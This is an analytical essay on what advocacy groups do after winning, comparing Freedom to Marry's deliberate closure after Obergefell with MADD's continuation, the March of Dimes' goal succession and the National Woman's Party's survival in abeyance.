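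Advocates can plan for some of this before they win. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik (2019) recommends dividing opponents, weakening the institutions that support them and considering whether a policy will make people feel they have lost status. He also defines backlash to include organizing that starts while a policy is still under debate. A campaign that looks for opponents only after its victory may find that its opponents have been organizing for years, as the winners of *Roe* did.

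## Freedom to Marry and the decision to close after winning

The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry to win same-sex marriage throughout the United States. He planned from the start to close the group once it won, and the group promised to do so. The Supreme Court granted its whole demand in *Obergefell v. Hodges* on June 26, 2015, and the group stopped work eight months later. It chose to close even though it still had money and staff when the ruling came.

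### One goal and a route to it

Wolfson had worked on the Hawaii lawsuit that gave same-sex couples their first court victories, in 1993 and 1996. Opponents then persuaded Hawaii's voters to amend the state constitution before the state supreme court could hear the appeal. In its history of the campaign, Freedom to Marry concludes that a court victory is useless if the winners can't defend it.

In 2001 the Evelyn & Walter Haas Jr. Fund offered Wolfson a $2.5 million challenge grant, then the largest foundation award in the gay-rights movement's history. Freedom to Marry launched in 2003. Wolfson expected the Supreme Court to settle the question eventually, but only after enough states and enough of the public had accepted same-sex marriage. Freedom to Marry's *The Roadmap to Victory* describes three tracks of work: winning marriage in more states, building majority support, and ending the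 federal government's refusal to recognize same-sex marriages. The group's benchmark was *Loving v. Virginia*, which struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in 1967, after 34 states had dropped theirs. By the time of *Obergefell*, same-sex couples could marry in 37 states, and public support had risen from 27 percent in 1996 to 63 percent.

Freedom to Marry naturally puts itself at the center of this story. Soskis (2018), in *Philanthropy’s Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, a review written for a grantmaker, warns that it is easy to work backward from a success and find a tidy chain of causes. The Hawaii lawsuit, for example, began without help from the large gay-rights groups or their usual funders. In 2005 several funders and advocacy groups agreed on a plan, known as 10-10-10-20, to seek marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten, more limited protections in ten,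 and friendlier public opinion in the other twenty. Freedom to Marry led the national campaign, but other organizations could also plan, raise money and go to court, so the movement could more easily do without it.

### How donors pooled their money

Eleven funders formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative in 2004 to choose grants together. According to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018), they pooled more than $20 million and used what they learned to guide their separate giving. The collaborative could fund only charities, which US tax law allows to do very little lobbying, so it mostly paid for public education. Foundation support for marriage and civil-union advocacy grew from just over $2 million in 2002 to nearly $12 million in 2012, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

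Lobbying and ballot campaigns needed a different kind of funding. Freedom to Marry set up a separate lobbying arm in 2010, and in March 2012 it launched the Win More States Fund to raise $3 million for that year's state campaigns. The Advocate (2012) reported that the fund reached its target more than two months early, and that over $1 million came from Republican-affiliated donors. One of them, the investor Paul Singer, who had a gay son, had given Freedom to Marry $1.7 million since the previous year. That November, voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, and voters in Minnesota rejected a ban on it.

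Republican donors gave the campaign credibility with politicians who would have ignored a traditional gay-rights group. But these donors had agreed to fund the campaign for same-sex marriage, and many probably had no interest in the rest of the movement's agenda.

### Winding down

Freedom to Marry's charitable arm grew quickly and then spent everything it had. The figures come from ProPublica's *Freedom To Marry Inc*, a summary of its tax filings:

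| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $2.8 million | $2.7 million | $754,000 |
| 2012 | $4.3 million | $3.8 million | $1.2 million |
| 2013 | $7.7 million | $6.7 million | $2.2 million |
| 2014 | $5.7 million | $7.2 million | $737,000 |
| 2015 | $6.5 million | $6.9 million | $374,000 |
| 2016 | $642 | $375,000 | $0 |

The group had about 30 employees in the summer of 2015, according to Metro Weekly (2015). Wolfson had worried that the prospect of losing their jobs would distract them while the Supreme Court was deciding the case. In January 2015 he promised them at least three months' pay after the ruling, with flexible hours so they could look for work.

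On July 9, more than a thousand people, including Vice President Joe Biden, attended a party celebrating the victory and the group's closure. Freedom to Marry closed its Washington office that summer and stopped accepting donations through its website. It ran its final payroll on December 31, and Dallas Voice reported that the group's last day of business was February 29, 2016. The lobbying arm closed its bank accounts in September 2016 and expected to dissolve legally in 2017, according to its final tax filing, reproduced on the nonprofit-data site Siviq.

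The lobbying arm still had about $1.8 million at the end of 2015 and gave nearly all of it away. Georgetown University received $500,000 for a project on the campaign's lessons, and the Advocacy Fund, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $431,000. Another $720,000 went to the four legal organizations that had worked on the *Obergefell* cases: Lambda Legal, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), GLAD and the National Center for Lesbian Rights. Freedom for All Americans, a new group that fought discrimination against gay and transgender people, received $150,000.

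Employees sorted their files and emails for archives at Yale and the University of Southern California and wrote guides to the campaign's advertising, fundraising and state coalitions for a permanent website. The University of California, Berkeley, also recorded 23 interviews totaling nearly 100 hours, which Price (2017) announced that April in *U. of California Berkeley*.

### Should it have stayed open?

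Wolfson thought the promise to close helped the campaign succeed. Donors knew that their money would go to the marriage campaign, and employees had no reason to save resources for a later project. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the group was never going to "flail around trying to keep ourselves in business". The promise didn't scare donors away at the end. The charitable arm's revenue was 14 percent higher in 2015 than in 2014, although it stopped raising money partway through the year. But a pending Supreme Court case would have attracted donations anyway, so the increase doesn't show that the promise helped.

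Closing also freed experienced staff to do other work the movement needed. Some joined Freedom for All Americans, which began in Freedom to Marry's New York office. If Minkoff is right that having more organizations makes it harder for each to raise money, the closure may also have helped the groups that remained. Freedom to Marry could have kept its team together by adopting a new goal, as Mothers Against Drunk Driving did, but it would have had to persuade its donors to care about that goal.

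The strongest reason to keep Freedom to Marry open was that its staff could do more as a team than separately. Over several years, they had learned how to persuade undecided voters, partly by talking less about rights and benefits and more about love and commitment. A website can preserve that advice, but not a working relationship with a Republican donor or a coalition in Maine.

Closing may also have encouraged people to think the whole struggle was over. Kevin Jennings, who ran the Arcus Foundation, a major funder of gay and transgender causes, worried that the ruling was "creating a false impression that this problem is solved". Mara Keisling of the National Center for Transgender Equality said public interest in transgender people had not brought her field more money. But both were concerned about the ruling's effect, which would have been much the same if Freedom to Marry had stayed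 open.

After Freedom to Marry closed, no national organization worked solely on defending same-sex marriage. The group could have kept a small office open for this. If three people could have run it for $450,000 a year, the $1.8 million that the lobbying arm gave away would have funded it for four years, until 2020. The first serious threat to the ruling came in 2022, so the office would have closed before then unless it had found new donors in the quiet years. Giving the money to permanent legal organizations was probably the better choice.

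### A closure with work left to do

Other groups closed after the ruling. The Advocate (2015) reported in August that the American Foundation for Equal Rights, which had fought California's ban on same-sex marriage in court, would close. Empire State Pride Agenda, New York's main gay-rights lobby, is a more useful comparison because it had always had more than one goal. It announced its closure in December 2015, the same day Freedom to Marry's employees finished packing, according to *Equality is necessary, but it is not enough (2015)*.

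Pride Agenda said it had achieved its main goals. New York had allowed same-sex marriage since 2011, and Governor Andrew Cuomo had just announced regulations to protect transgender people from discrimination. But a later governor could have withdrawn the regulations, and the legislature had repeatedly failed to put the same protections into law. Activists founded a new group, Equality New York, in 2016, and the law passed in January 2019. The movement in New York recovered, but it had to rebuild a statewide lobby while the bill was still stalled. Freedom to Marry left no such bill behind, because the Court had granted its one demand in full.

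### What happened to the wider movement

Money for gay and transgender causes did not collapse. MAP's *2016 National LGBT Movement Report* (2016) found that revenue rose between 2014 and 2015 across 36 organizations that together accounted for 75 percent of the movement's advocacy groups' combined budgets. According to Funders for LGBTQ Issues, foundation grants rose from $160.7 million in 2015 to $202.3 million in 2016, though part of the increase was a response to the June 2016 massacre at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando.

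These totals can't show what Freedom to Marry's own donors did next. Soskis cites $784.3 million in funding from the top 100 foundations for 2010 to 2015, or about $131 million a year. Freedom to Marry's charitable arm took in $6.5 million in its last full year, about 5 percent of that annual average. Even if all its donors had left the cause, the movement's total funding might still have grown.

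The movement did much worse in state legislatures and in a Houston referendum. In November 2015 the city's voters repealed an antidiscrimination ordinance by 61 to 39 percent, after opponents claimed it would let men into women's restrooms. In March 2016, about three weeks after Freedom to Marry's last day, North Carolina restricted which restrooms transgender people could use in schools and government buildings. NBC News, using data from the ACLU and Freedom for All Americans, counted 41 bills against gay and transgender people in 2018 and nearly 240 in the first months of 2022, most of them aimed at transgender people. The ACLU counted more than 500 in 2023.

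Losing on marriage pushed some conservative groups toward this issue. Terry Schilling, president of the American Principles Project, told The New York Times in 2023 they had needed to find a subject that candidates were comfortable discussing. They would have needed one whether or not Freedom to Marry stayed open. Its closure is also a poor explanation for the Houston vote, because its employees were still on the payroll then.

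If Freedom to Marry had stayed open, it might have helped fight the bills, but only by taking up a new cause. Some of its methods carried over. In 2018 about 68 percent of Massachusetts voters voted to keep a state law protecting transgender people in public places, after a campaign whose co-chair also worked for Freedom for All Americans. But that was one vote in a liberal state, and legislatures elsewhere passed many of the bills without putting them to voters.

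### Who defended the ruling

The first serious threat came in June 2022, when Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the *Dobbs* abortion case that the Court should also reconsider *Obergefell*. Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act within six months, with votes from 12 Republicans in the Senate and 39 in the House. Freedom to Marry had worked on an earlier version of the bill, first introduced in 2009, but other organizations got the 2022 act passed. The act requires the federal government and every state to recognize same-sex marriages that were legal where they took place, though it doesn't require any state to perform them.

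Opponents tried again in 2025 to overturn *Obergefell*. Legislators in several states proposed resolutions asking the Supreme Court to do so, and Idaho's House passed one. In June the Southern Baptist Convention also called for the ruling to be overturned. Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who owed damages to a couple she had refused a marriage license, asked the Court to overturn it, but in November the Court declined to hear her case, with no recorded dissent. In December a Texas justice of the peace filed a federal lawsuit against the ruling, and in January 2026 a coalition of conservative groups launched Greater Than, a public campaign against it. None of these efforts has overturned the ruling so far.

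The trend in Republican support is more worrying for defenders of the ruling. In Gallup's polls, it rose from 37 percent in 2015 to 55 percent in 2021 and 2022, then fell to 41 percent in 2025. Overall support fell only from 71 to 68 percent between 2022 and 2025, because Democrats remained strongly in favor. The Republican decline began more than six years after Freedom to Marry closed, so the closure probably didn't cause it. The fight over transgender issues seems a more likely cause. Still, Freedom to Marry had been unusually good at finding Republican donors and spokespeople, and by 2022 nobody was doing that work on the same scale.

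### When it is safe to close

This history suggests three conditions for closing safely: the win is largely self-enforcing, the people who benefit would notice if they lost it, and other organizations can defend it.

*Obergefell* was nearly self-enforcing, because a couple who are refused a license know it immediately and can sue the official responsible. Davis spent five days in jail in September 2015, and her deputies began issuing licenses while she was there. A few Alabama counties avoided the issue for years by refusing licenses to everyone. Arkansas refused to list both women in a married couple on their child's birth certificate until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2017. The National Center for Lesbian Rights, which received some of Freedom to Marry's leftover money, helped bring that case. Discrimination by a New York landlord is much harder to detect, which made Pride Agenda's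 closure riskier.

Beneficiaries would notice if the ruling were overturned. The Williams Institute, a research center at UCLA, estimated in 2025 that there were 823,000 married same-sex couples in the country, more than twice as many as in 2015. Their families, employers and neighbors have had a decade to get used to those marriages. But the Respect for Marriage Act now protects most existing marriages, so the people with the most to lose are those who haven't married yet. Many of them are children or have no partner, and they would be about as hard to organize as the women who might someday need an abortion.

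Other organizations could defend the ruling in court and, as they did in 2022, in Congress. *Obergefell* was also much safer from voters than the Hawaii decision had been, because a federal constitutional amendment needs the approval of 38 states. The remaining danger was a change in the Supreme Court's membership, which a marriage group with 30 employees could have done little about. Of the five justices in the 2015 majority, only Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor are still on the Court.

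Freedom to Marry might have done more about the old state bans. *Obergefell* made them unenforceable but left legislatures and voters to repeal them, and more than half the states still have one. If the Supreme Court overturned the ruling, many of those states could stop issuing licenses to same-sex couples. The best time to repeal the bans was between 2015 and 2022, when Republican support for same-sex marriage was rising, but only Nevada removed one from its constitution then. California, Colorado and Hawaii followed in 2024, and Virginia is due to vote in November 2026.

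## How Mothers Against Drunk Driving kept going after 1984

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) won its first big demand within four years of its founding but, unlike Freedom to Marry, stayed open afterward. Candace Lightner started the group in California in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, Cari. According to HISTORY.com's *MADD founder's daughter killed by drunk driver* (2009), Cari was walking to a church carnival, and police had arrested the same driver less than a week earlier for another drunk-driving hit-and-run. EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) begins* says the group put most of its early effort into raising the drinking age to 21.

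President Reagan signed the National Minimum Drinking Age Act in July 1984. The act left drinking ages to the states but withheld part of the federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. MADD notes that all fifty states had complied by 1988.

Most of the harm from drunk driving continued after the 1984 drinking-age law passed. The law did nothing about drunk drivers over 21, and about 18,000 people died in drunk-driving crashes in 1985. MADD's first mission statement began with aid to the victims of drunk drivers and their families, and no drinking-age law could finish that work.

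### The goals that followed

MADD later pushed to lower the legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood to 0.08 percent. A 1982 federal law had already offered states money to cut the limit from 0.15 to 0.10 percent, according to InfluenceWatch's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*. In 2000 Congress again threatened to withhold states' highway money, and by 2005 every state had adopted the 0.08 limit. Utah has since lowered its limit to 0.05.

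MADD also campaigned for ignition interlocks, breathalyzers that stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Since 2006 it has asked states to require one for everyone convicted of drunk driving, including first offenders. By June 2026, 34 states and the District of Columbia had this requirement, according to MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026). The 5.7 million figure is a poor measure of lives saved, because one driver can account for several blocked attempts and most drunk trips don't end in a crash.

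MADD's most ambitious goal was to have technology that prevents drunk driving built into every new car. The HALT Drunk Driving Act, part of the 2021 infrastructure law, directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars, to require technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The technology has to be passive, meaning that the driver doesn't have to blow into anything. The act is named after the Abbas family, five of whom died when a drunk driver hit their car in 2019. MADD called the act the most important legislation in the organization's history.

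### A mandate without a rule

NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by November 2024, though the law allows an extension of up to three years. In its February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the agency gave no date for a rule and said existing systems made too many mistakes. It still had not proposed one by late October, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a Blaze Media opinion column against the mandate.

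False alarms are a serious technical objection. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, perhaps 127 million of them drunk. A detector that was right on 99.9 percent of trips would wrongly stop about 227 million sober trips and correctly stop about 127 million drunk ones, so nearly two thirds of the stopped drivers would be sober. NHTSA expects only "millions to tens of millions" of errors at that accuracy, so it must be assuming something narrower, but it also says no technology it knows of comes close to 99.9 percent. MADD replies in *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) that several suppliers already have working systems and that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. That estimate assumes every new car has it, and old cars take decades to leave the road.

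Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" that would let the government control people's cars, although the law authorizes no remote control. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against defunding the mandate, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech* reported that 57 Republicans voted with the majority and that a new attempt to repeal the mandate outright came in the spring. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to block money for the rule, according to Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. The committee then approved the whole spending bill 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

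The law MADD sought has therefore passed, but the policy it requires is not yet in place. If MADD had closed in 2021, the mandate would have faced these votes without its main advocate.

### New victims every year

Mothers Against Drunk Driving has less persuading to do than most movements, because drunk driving leaves thousands of families newly bereaved every year, and they already know that the danger matters.

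Deaths after 1984 kept bringing new advocates into the movement. Jennifer Levi's 18-year-old son, Braun, died in May 2025 when a suspected drunk driver hit him in Manhattan Beach, California. She began working with MADD, and 16 months later Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law named after her son, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom signs 4 new California DUI laws; advocates want more*. State Senator Bob Archuleta, who wrote the bill, had lost a granddaughter to a drunk driver. Sheila Lockwood, whose son died in 2018, is now MADD's national ambassador. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost her sister's family in the 2019 crash, became an advocate for the federal mandate.

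The membership equation gives a rough idea of how much this helps. NHTSA counted 11,904 drunk-driving deaths in 2024. If each death leaves ten people in deep grief and one in a hundred of them volunteers, the group gains about 1,190 recruits a year, even without newspaper coverage. If a seventh of volunteers leave each year, membership levels off at around 8,300, where departures equal arrivals. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that very few of the bereaved need to join to sustain a group the size of MADD, which reported 8,582 volunteers in 2013.

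If drunk-driving deaths halved, this source of recruits would halve too, so the group would shrink along with the problem instead of collapsing while most of the problem remained.

The yearly death count gives MADD a reason to be in the news when nothing else has happened. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama AAA and MADD spread warning about Thanksgiving drinking and driving* (2026) reports that in November 2026 MADD and the motorists' association AAA publicized the finding that half of all traffic deaths on Thanksgiving Day in 2024 involved a driver over the legal alcohol limit. The government collects the data, which saves MADD the expense and makes the numbers harder to dismiss as propaganda. MADD can treat a fall in the count as a sign that its campaign is working and a rise as a sign that the country needs more of it. This is convenient for fundraising, but it means that the group can claim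 support from almost any result.

### Work for the local chapters

MADD keeps its volunteers active between legislative fights by having them accompany victims to court, hold vigils and speak in schools. The national group also runs a 24-hour telephone line for victims. MADD (2026) says it has served nearly one million victims and survivors. This work also brings in members, because a mother who gets help from a chapter may later run it.

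The sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson studied local groups against drunk driving, including chapters of MADD and of a smaller organization, Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID). In a 1996 article, they found that leaders' effort helped explain how many members and how much money and volunteer labor a group attracted. Dorius and McCarthy, in *Understanding activist leadership effort in the movement opposing drinking and driving*, then asked why some leaders worked harder than others. Their model explained 45 percent of the variation in weekly effort, and two of the strongest predictors were support for victims and a more complex organization. Victim support may keep leaders committed, but hard-working leaders may also be more likely to start support programs and set up committees to run them.

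Edwards and McCarthy (2004), in *Strategy Matters*, studied which MADD chapters survived in the short term. They found that the value of social ties, which help a group get started, depended on the chapter's strategy. Local enthusiasm evidently wasn't enough to keep every chapter open.

McCarthy and Wolfson argued in 1992 that the campaign against drunk driving was a consensus movement, with very broad support and little organized opposition. Hardly anyone defends drunk driving, so police departments, schools and government agencies were willing to help. In the same book, Michael Schwartz and Shuva Paul objected that such movements are better at collecting resources than at mobilizing people. MADD's figures partly support their objection, since it has claimed more than three million members and supporters, several hundred times its reported number of volunteers. But a few thousand volunteers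 who sit with families in court can do a great deal, and the other members and supporters may still give money.

MADD's chapters have also stayed busy because they had to win the interlock law separately in each state, though a success in one could be used to press neighboring states. In August 2026, a California State Senate committee gutted a bill to require interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving, according to CalMatters' *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through ‘hostile amendments’* (2026). Of the 17 traffic-safety bills in the original package, four became law. Two of those won't take effect until 2031 because the state can't yet track convictions well enough to enforce them, as Streetsblog California's *Newsom Signs Bi-Partisan Package of New DUI Laws* (2026) explains. MADD and its allies plan to try again in 2027.

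### The organization lasted longer than the progress

EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)* counts about 100 chapters at the end of 1982, 320 in 1985 and more than 600 since the start of this century. The last figure probably isn't comparable with the others, because a similar count of 600 included state organizations and small "community action teams". Still, MADD clearly kept growing after the 1984 act.

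MADD's income has probably fallen in real terms since 1994. Money magazine reported that year that telemarketers had raised more than $38 million for the group, though that total may cover more than one year. Prices have roughly doubled since then, and in 2023 MADD took in $36.6 million and spent $39.1 million.

The death counts in the table cover crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more. The counts come from NHTSA, and EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026) reported the 2024 figure.

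| Year | Drunk-driving deaths | Share of all traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 21,113 | 48% |
| 1985 | 18,125 | 41% |
| 1994 | 13,390 | 33% |
| 2000 | 13,324 | 32% |
| 2010 | 10,136 | 31% |
| 2019 | 10,196 | 28% |
| 2021 | 13,617 | 31% |
| 2023 | 12,429 | 30% |
| 2024 | 11,904 | 30% |

Drunk-driving deaths fell by 37 percent in the twelve years to 1994 and by only 11 percent in the next thirty. They rose sharply during the pandemic, and in 2024 they were still 17 percent above their 2019 level. The decline in deaths has therefore been less steady than the movement's growth in offices and laws since 1980.

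### Goal succession and the March of Dimes

Goal succession occurs when an organization adopts a new goal after it meets its original one or that goal becomes irrelevant. The standard example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known as the March of Dimes. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which researchers declared safe and effective in April 1955. The United States had about 58,000 cases of polio in 1952 and fewer than 1,000 ten years later.

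The sociologist David Sills was studying the foundation's volunteers at the time. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he argued that an organization can survive reaching its goal, and that the foundation could probably find another goal. Its national network of chapters could work on other diseases, and many volunteers valued the organization as well as the fight against polio. Sills contrasted the foundation with the Townsend organization, whose clubs had turned to social activities and selling vitamins after the Social Security Act. In 1958 the foundation chose birth defects as its main new cause, and it still works on the health of mothers and babies.

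An organization that survives by changing its goal may leave part of its original work to others. Changing goals did little harm to the fight against polio in the United States, where doctors and health departments could give the vaccine without a mass movement. But polio continued in poorer countries, and when a global eradication campaign began in the 1980s, Rotary clubs supplied most of its volunteers and private money.

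MADD is a weaker example of goal succession than people sometimes assume, because the drinking age, the 0.08 limit and interlocks were all means of stopping drunk driving, a goal the group has never reached. The March of Dimes had to explain to polio donors why they should care about birth defects, but MADD could keep asking for money for the same cause. MADD's clearest change came in 1999, when it added preventing underage drinking to its mission, whether or not the drinker drives.

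### Criticisms of the group

Lightner left MADD in 1985, amid a dispute with its board. The chapters carried on without her, although Davenport would count a founder's departure as a sign of demobilization. In 2002 Lightner told The Washington Times that MADD had become "far more neo-prohibitionist than I had ever wanted or envisioned". By then she had worked for a restaurant-industry group that opposed the 0.08 limit. That is some reason to discount her view, but it doesn't refute it.

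The 1999 change supports Lightner's complaint, since a teenager who drinks at home endangers nobody on the road. But the 1984 act, which she had led the campaign for, also restricted drinking by people who didn't drive. If MADD was drifting toward prohibition, the drift began under her. MADD's allies in the alcohol industry also weaken the charge. It worked with the brewer Anheuser-Busch in 1983 to promote responsible drinking, according to the encyclopedia.com entry *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*, and the main trade group for American distillers now defends the in-car mandate. The Anti-Saloon League would not have had the support of alcohol producers. The distillers do, however, have a commercial reason to prefer a rule that targets drunk drivers over one that restricts sales.

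Critics have also objected to how much MADD spends on raising money. According to the 1994 report, telemarketers kept nearly half of what they raised. In 2005 the American Institute of Philanthropy, a charity watchdog, cut MADD's grade from C to D and said that up to 58 percent of its revenue went to fundraising and management. Part of the disagreement is over accounting, because MADD counted many appeals as public education if they also warned people about drunk driving. That is fair for a leaflet with useful advice, but much less so for a phone call that mostly asks for a donation. The high costs mean that MADD's revenue overstates how much help it could provide, though they don't show that its victim services were worthless.

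The hardest dispute to settle is how much of the fall in deaths MADD caused. The group says it has saved nearly 500,000 lives. If deaths had stayed at their 1982 level, a little over 300,000 more people would have died by 2024, so MADD is claiming credit for more than the entire decline, unless deaths would otherwise have risen as people drove more. MADD has also compared 25,000 deaths a year in 1980 with about 10,000 in 2020. The 1980 figure probably counts crashes no matter how little alcohol a driver had drunk, but the 2020 figure does not.

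As a rough comparison, deaths per mile driven fell by about 70 percent in drunk-driving crashes and by about 40 percent in all other crashes between 1982 and 2023. Seat belts, airbags and better emergency care reduced deaths in both kinds of crash, so they probably explain a large part of the fall in drunk-driving deaths but not all of it. Some of the rest came from other causes, such as an aging population and a decline in drinking during the 1980s and 1990s. Britain had no campaign group of similar size, yet its drunk-driving deaths fell from about 1,600 in 1979 to under 300 a year in the 2010s.

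The case for MADD is stronger in studies of particular laws. A 2001 review led by Ruth Shults found that 0.08 laws typically reduced alcohol-related deaths by about 7 percent, and that a higher drinking age reduced crashes among the affected age groups by 10 to 16 percent. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum disputed the second finding in 2009, arguing that raising the drinking age had reduced deaths mainly in states that did so before Congress forced them to, and that even there the effect soon faded. MADD probably sped up several laws that saved lives, and it may have helped to make drunk driving shameful, but nobody has separated that influence from everything else that changed.

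### What other movements could copy

A movement against a rare danger could ask the government to publish a yearly count of warning signs, such as false alarms in nuclear command systems or accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. This count would move people less than a list of the dead, but it would give the movement a regular occasion to speak and a public record that its opponents would also have to accept.

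It could also plan several demands in advance, so that winning one leads to the next, and pursue them in many states if states have the authority to act. A campaign for a single treaty can't do this as easily. Local groups also need regular work worth doing in a year without a bill, though it is harder to say what that work should be when there are no victims to help.

The supply of new members is the part of Mothers Against Drunk Driving's model that campaigns against an unprecedented catastrophe can't copy. They have no bereaved parents to recruit, and never will if the catastrophe kills everyone. They could recruit people who have suffered a smaller, related harm, but the campaign would then depend on that harm continuing. The test-ban campaign drew on fear of fallout, and SANE lost its donors once most tests moved underground.

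## How movements survive quiet periods

A movement that can't replace the members it loses may still last for decades if a small core stays. The sociologist Verta Taylor called this abeyance in *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), her article on American feminism from 1945 to the 1960s. She borrowed the term from Ephraim Mizruchi, who had studied how institutions such as religious communities and public work programs take in people who have no other place in society. *Abeyance* (Taylor and Crossley, 2022) describes a holding pattern in which a movement sustains itself and keeps challenging the authorities in a hostile political and cultural environment. Activity falls far below its peak, but the people who remain connect one wave of mobilization to the next.

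### The National Woman's Party

Taylor studied the National Woman's Party, led by Alice Paul. Its members picketed the White House for the vote in 1917, and many went to jail. After women won the vote in 1920, Paul turned the party toward an Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), which would ban legal discrimination by sex. Supporters introduced it in Congress in 1923. Congress passed it in 1972, but too few states ratified it.

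The party had about 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952, when only 200 were active. Taylor identified five features that helped so few women keep it going: long-serving members, strong commitment, exclusiveness, centralization and a rich internal culture.

Many of the leaders had joined during the suffrage campaign and were still working for women's rights thirty years later. They already knew how to lobby Congress each time the amendment came up. But long service also preserves old ideas. Nancy Whittier argues in *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* that each cohort of activists keeps the identity it formed on joining, so a movement changes when new cohorts replace old ones. The party had few newcomers to bring about that change.

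Strong commitment kept these women working when their work brought them little but ridicule. A popular 1947 book, *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex*, called feminists severe neurotics, and by then the party was the only group that still called itself feminist. Taylor found that members' lifelong commitment left them somewhat isolated. The party also expected so much of its members that it was hard for a woman with a job and young children to join.

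The leaders wanted a small vanguard, and one member described the party as an "elect body" that agreed on a single point. Such a group is hard to split over its goal, but its exclusiveness reduces recruitment toward zero. Exclusiveness also left the party almost entirely white. In December 1963, a party resolution complained that the civil rights bill then before Congress would not protect white Christian women born in the United States.

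Paul dominated the party even when someone else held its top office. This centralization kept the party focused on the ERA and let it act without long debates. But a letter circulated among members in 1947 accused her of treating her own circle as an elite and everyone else as "commonfolk". The national leaders would not let state branches expand, and the party lost some of its remaining members in quarrels over this in 1947 and 1953.

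Members of the National Woman's Party did much of their socializing at Belmont House, its headquarters near the Capitol, where some lived and others stayed while they lobbied. Their friendships and shared memories of being jailed for suffrage protests in 1917 gave them a reason to stay in the party when the Equal Rights Amendment was making little progress. That shared history had less appeal for women born too late to have taken part.

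These features slowed the party's decline but didn't stop it. The number of active members fell from 627 in 1947 to 200 in 1952, or about 20 percent a year. At that rate, only eight would have been left by 1966, when feminists founded a new national organization. A suffragist who was 25 in 1917 would have been 74 by then. Abeyance can sustain a movement for perhaps forty or fifty years, but not much longer if the core group doesn't recruit, because its members grow old and die.

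### The larger suffrage organization

The National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA) was larger and more moderate than the National Woman's Party, and claimed about 2 million members when women won the vote. In 1920 the League of Women Voters replaced it, aiming to educate new voters and press for reforms. By common estimates, the League began with only 5 to 10 percent of NAWSA's membership. This was goal succession on a much smaller scale, but the League still exists, and during the quiet decades it had far more members than the National Woman's Party.

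The League of Women Voters kept a national network of politically active women, but it opposed the Equal Rights Amendment until 1954, partly to protect laws that limited women's working hours. The National Woman's Party kept the demand for legal equality alive with only a tiny fraction as many members.

*The pitfalls of winning* compared the periodicals of the party and NAWSA, tracking each organization's collectivism, or its emphasis on acting as a group. Single-issue organizations responded faster and more sharply to their surroundings, which makes it harder for them to keep people mobilized for long.

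Periodicals show what editors chose to print, which may differ from what members did. The study also stops in 1930, before most of the party's quiet period. The party then spent four more decades on one amendment and survived, so a single issue evidently doesn't prevent survival, though it may make a large membership harder to keep.

### Missed opportunities

The main criticism of this research comes from *Missed Opportunities* (1999), in which Traci Sawyers and David Meyer argued that scholars had concentrated on what movements preserve during quiet periods and neglected what they lose. A movement focused on sustaining itself misses chances to influence policy. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody records the laws a larger movement might have won.

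The history of the ERA gives this criticism some support. Both major political parties had endorsed the amendment by 1944. In 1946 the Senate voted 38 to 35 for it, well short of the two thirds it needed. The Senate passed it in 1950 and again in 1953, but with a rider protecting special laws for women, which supporters thought defeated its purpose. The party's leaders were refusing to recruit during the years of these three votes. Still, labor unions strongly opposed the ERA, so a bigger party might also have failed.

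Defenders of abeyance can reply that movements seldom choose it. If few women would have joined a feminist group in 1950, the party lost little by staying small, and its survival let it use an opportunity that came later. Gornick and Meyer suggest in *Changing Political Opportunity* that a movement's success should be judged by changes in its prospects for further mobilization as well as by changes in policy. The party did better on mobilization than on policy in the 1950s. But this defense doesn't cover the leaders' decision to stop state branches from expanding. Some members clearly believed that other women would join, and the decision kept them from testing that belief.

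### Keeping a network and keeping pressure

The party's best opportunity came with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII banned discrimination by employers but at first did not mention sex. Party members lobbied Howard Smith, a segregationist congressman from Virginia who had long supported the ERA, and he proposed adding the word. The House agreed by 168 votes to 133. Representative Martha Griffiths, who argued for the change on the floor, had planned to propose it herself, so it might have happened without the party. But because the party had kept its old contacts and had a demand ready, its few members could use a bill that a far larger movement had forced onto the agenda.

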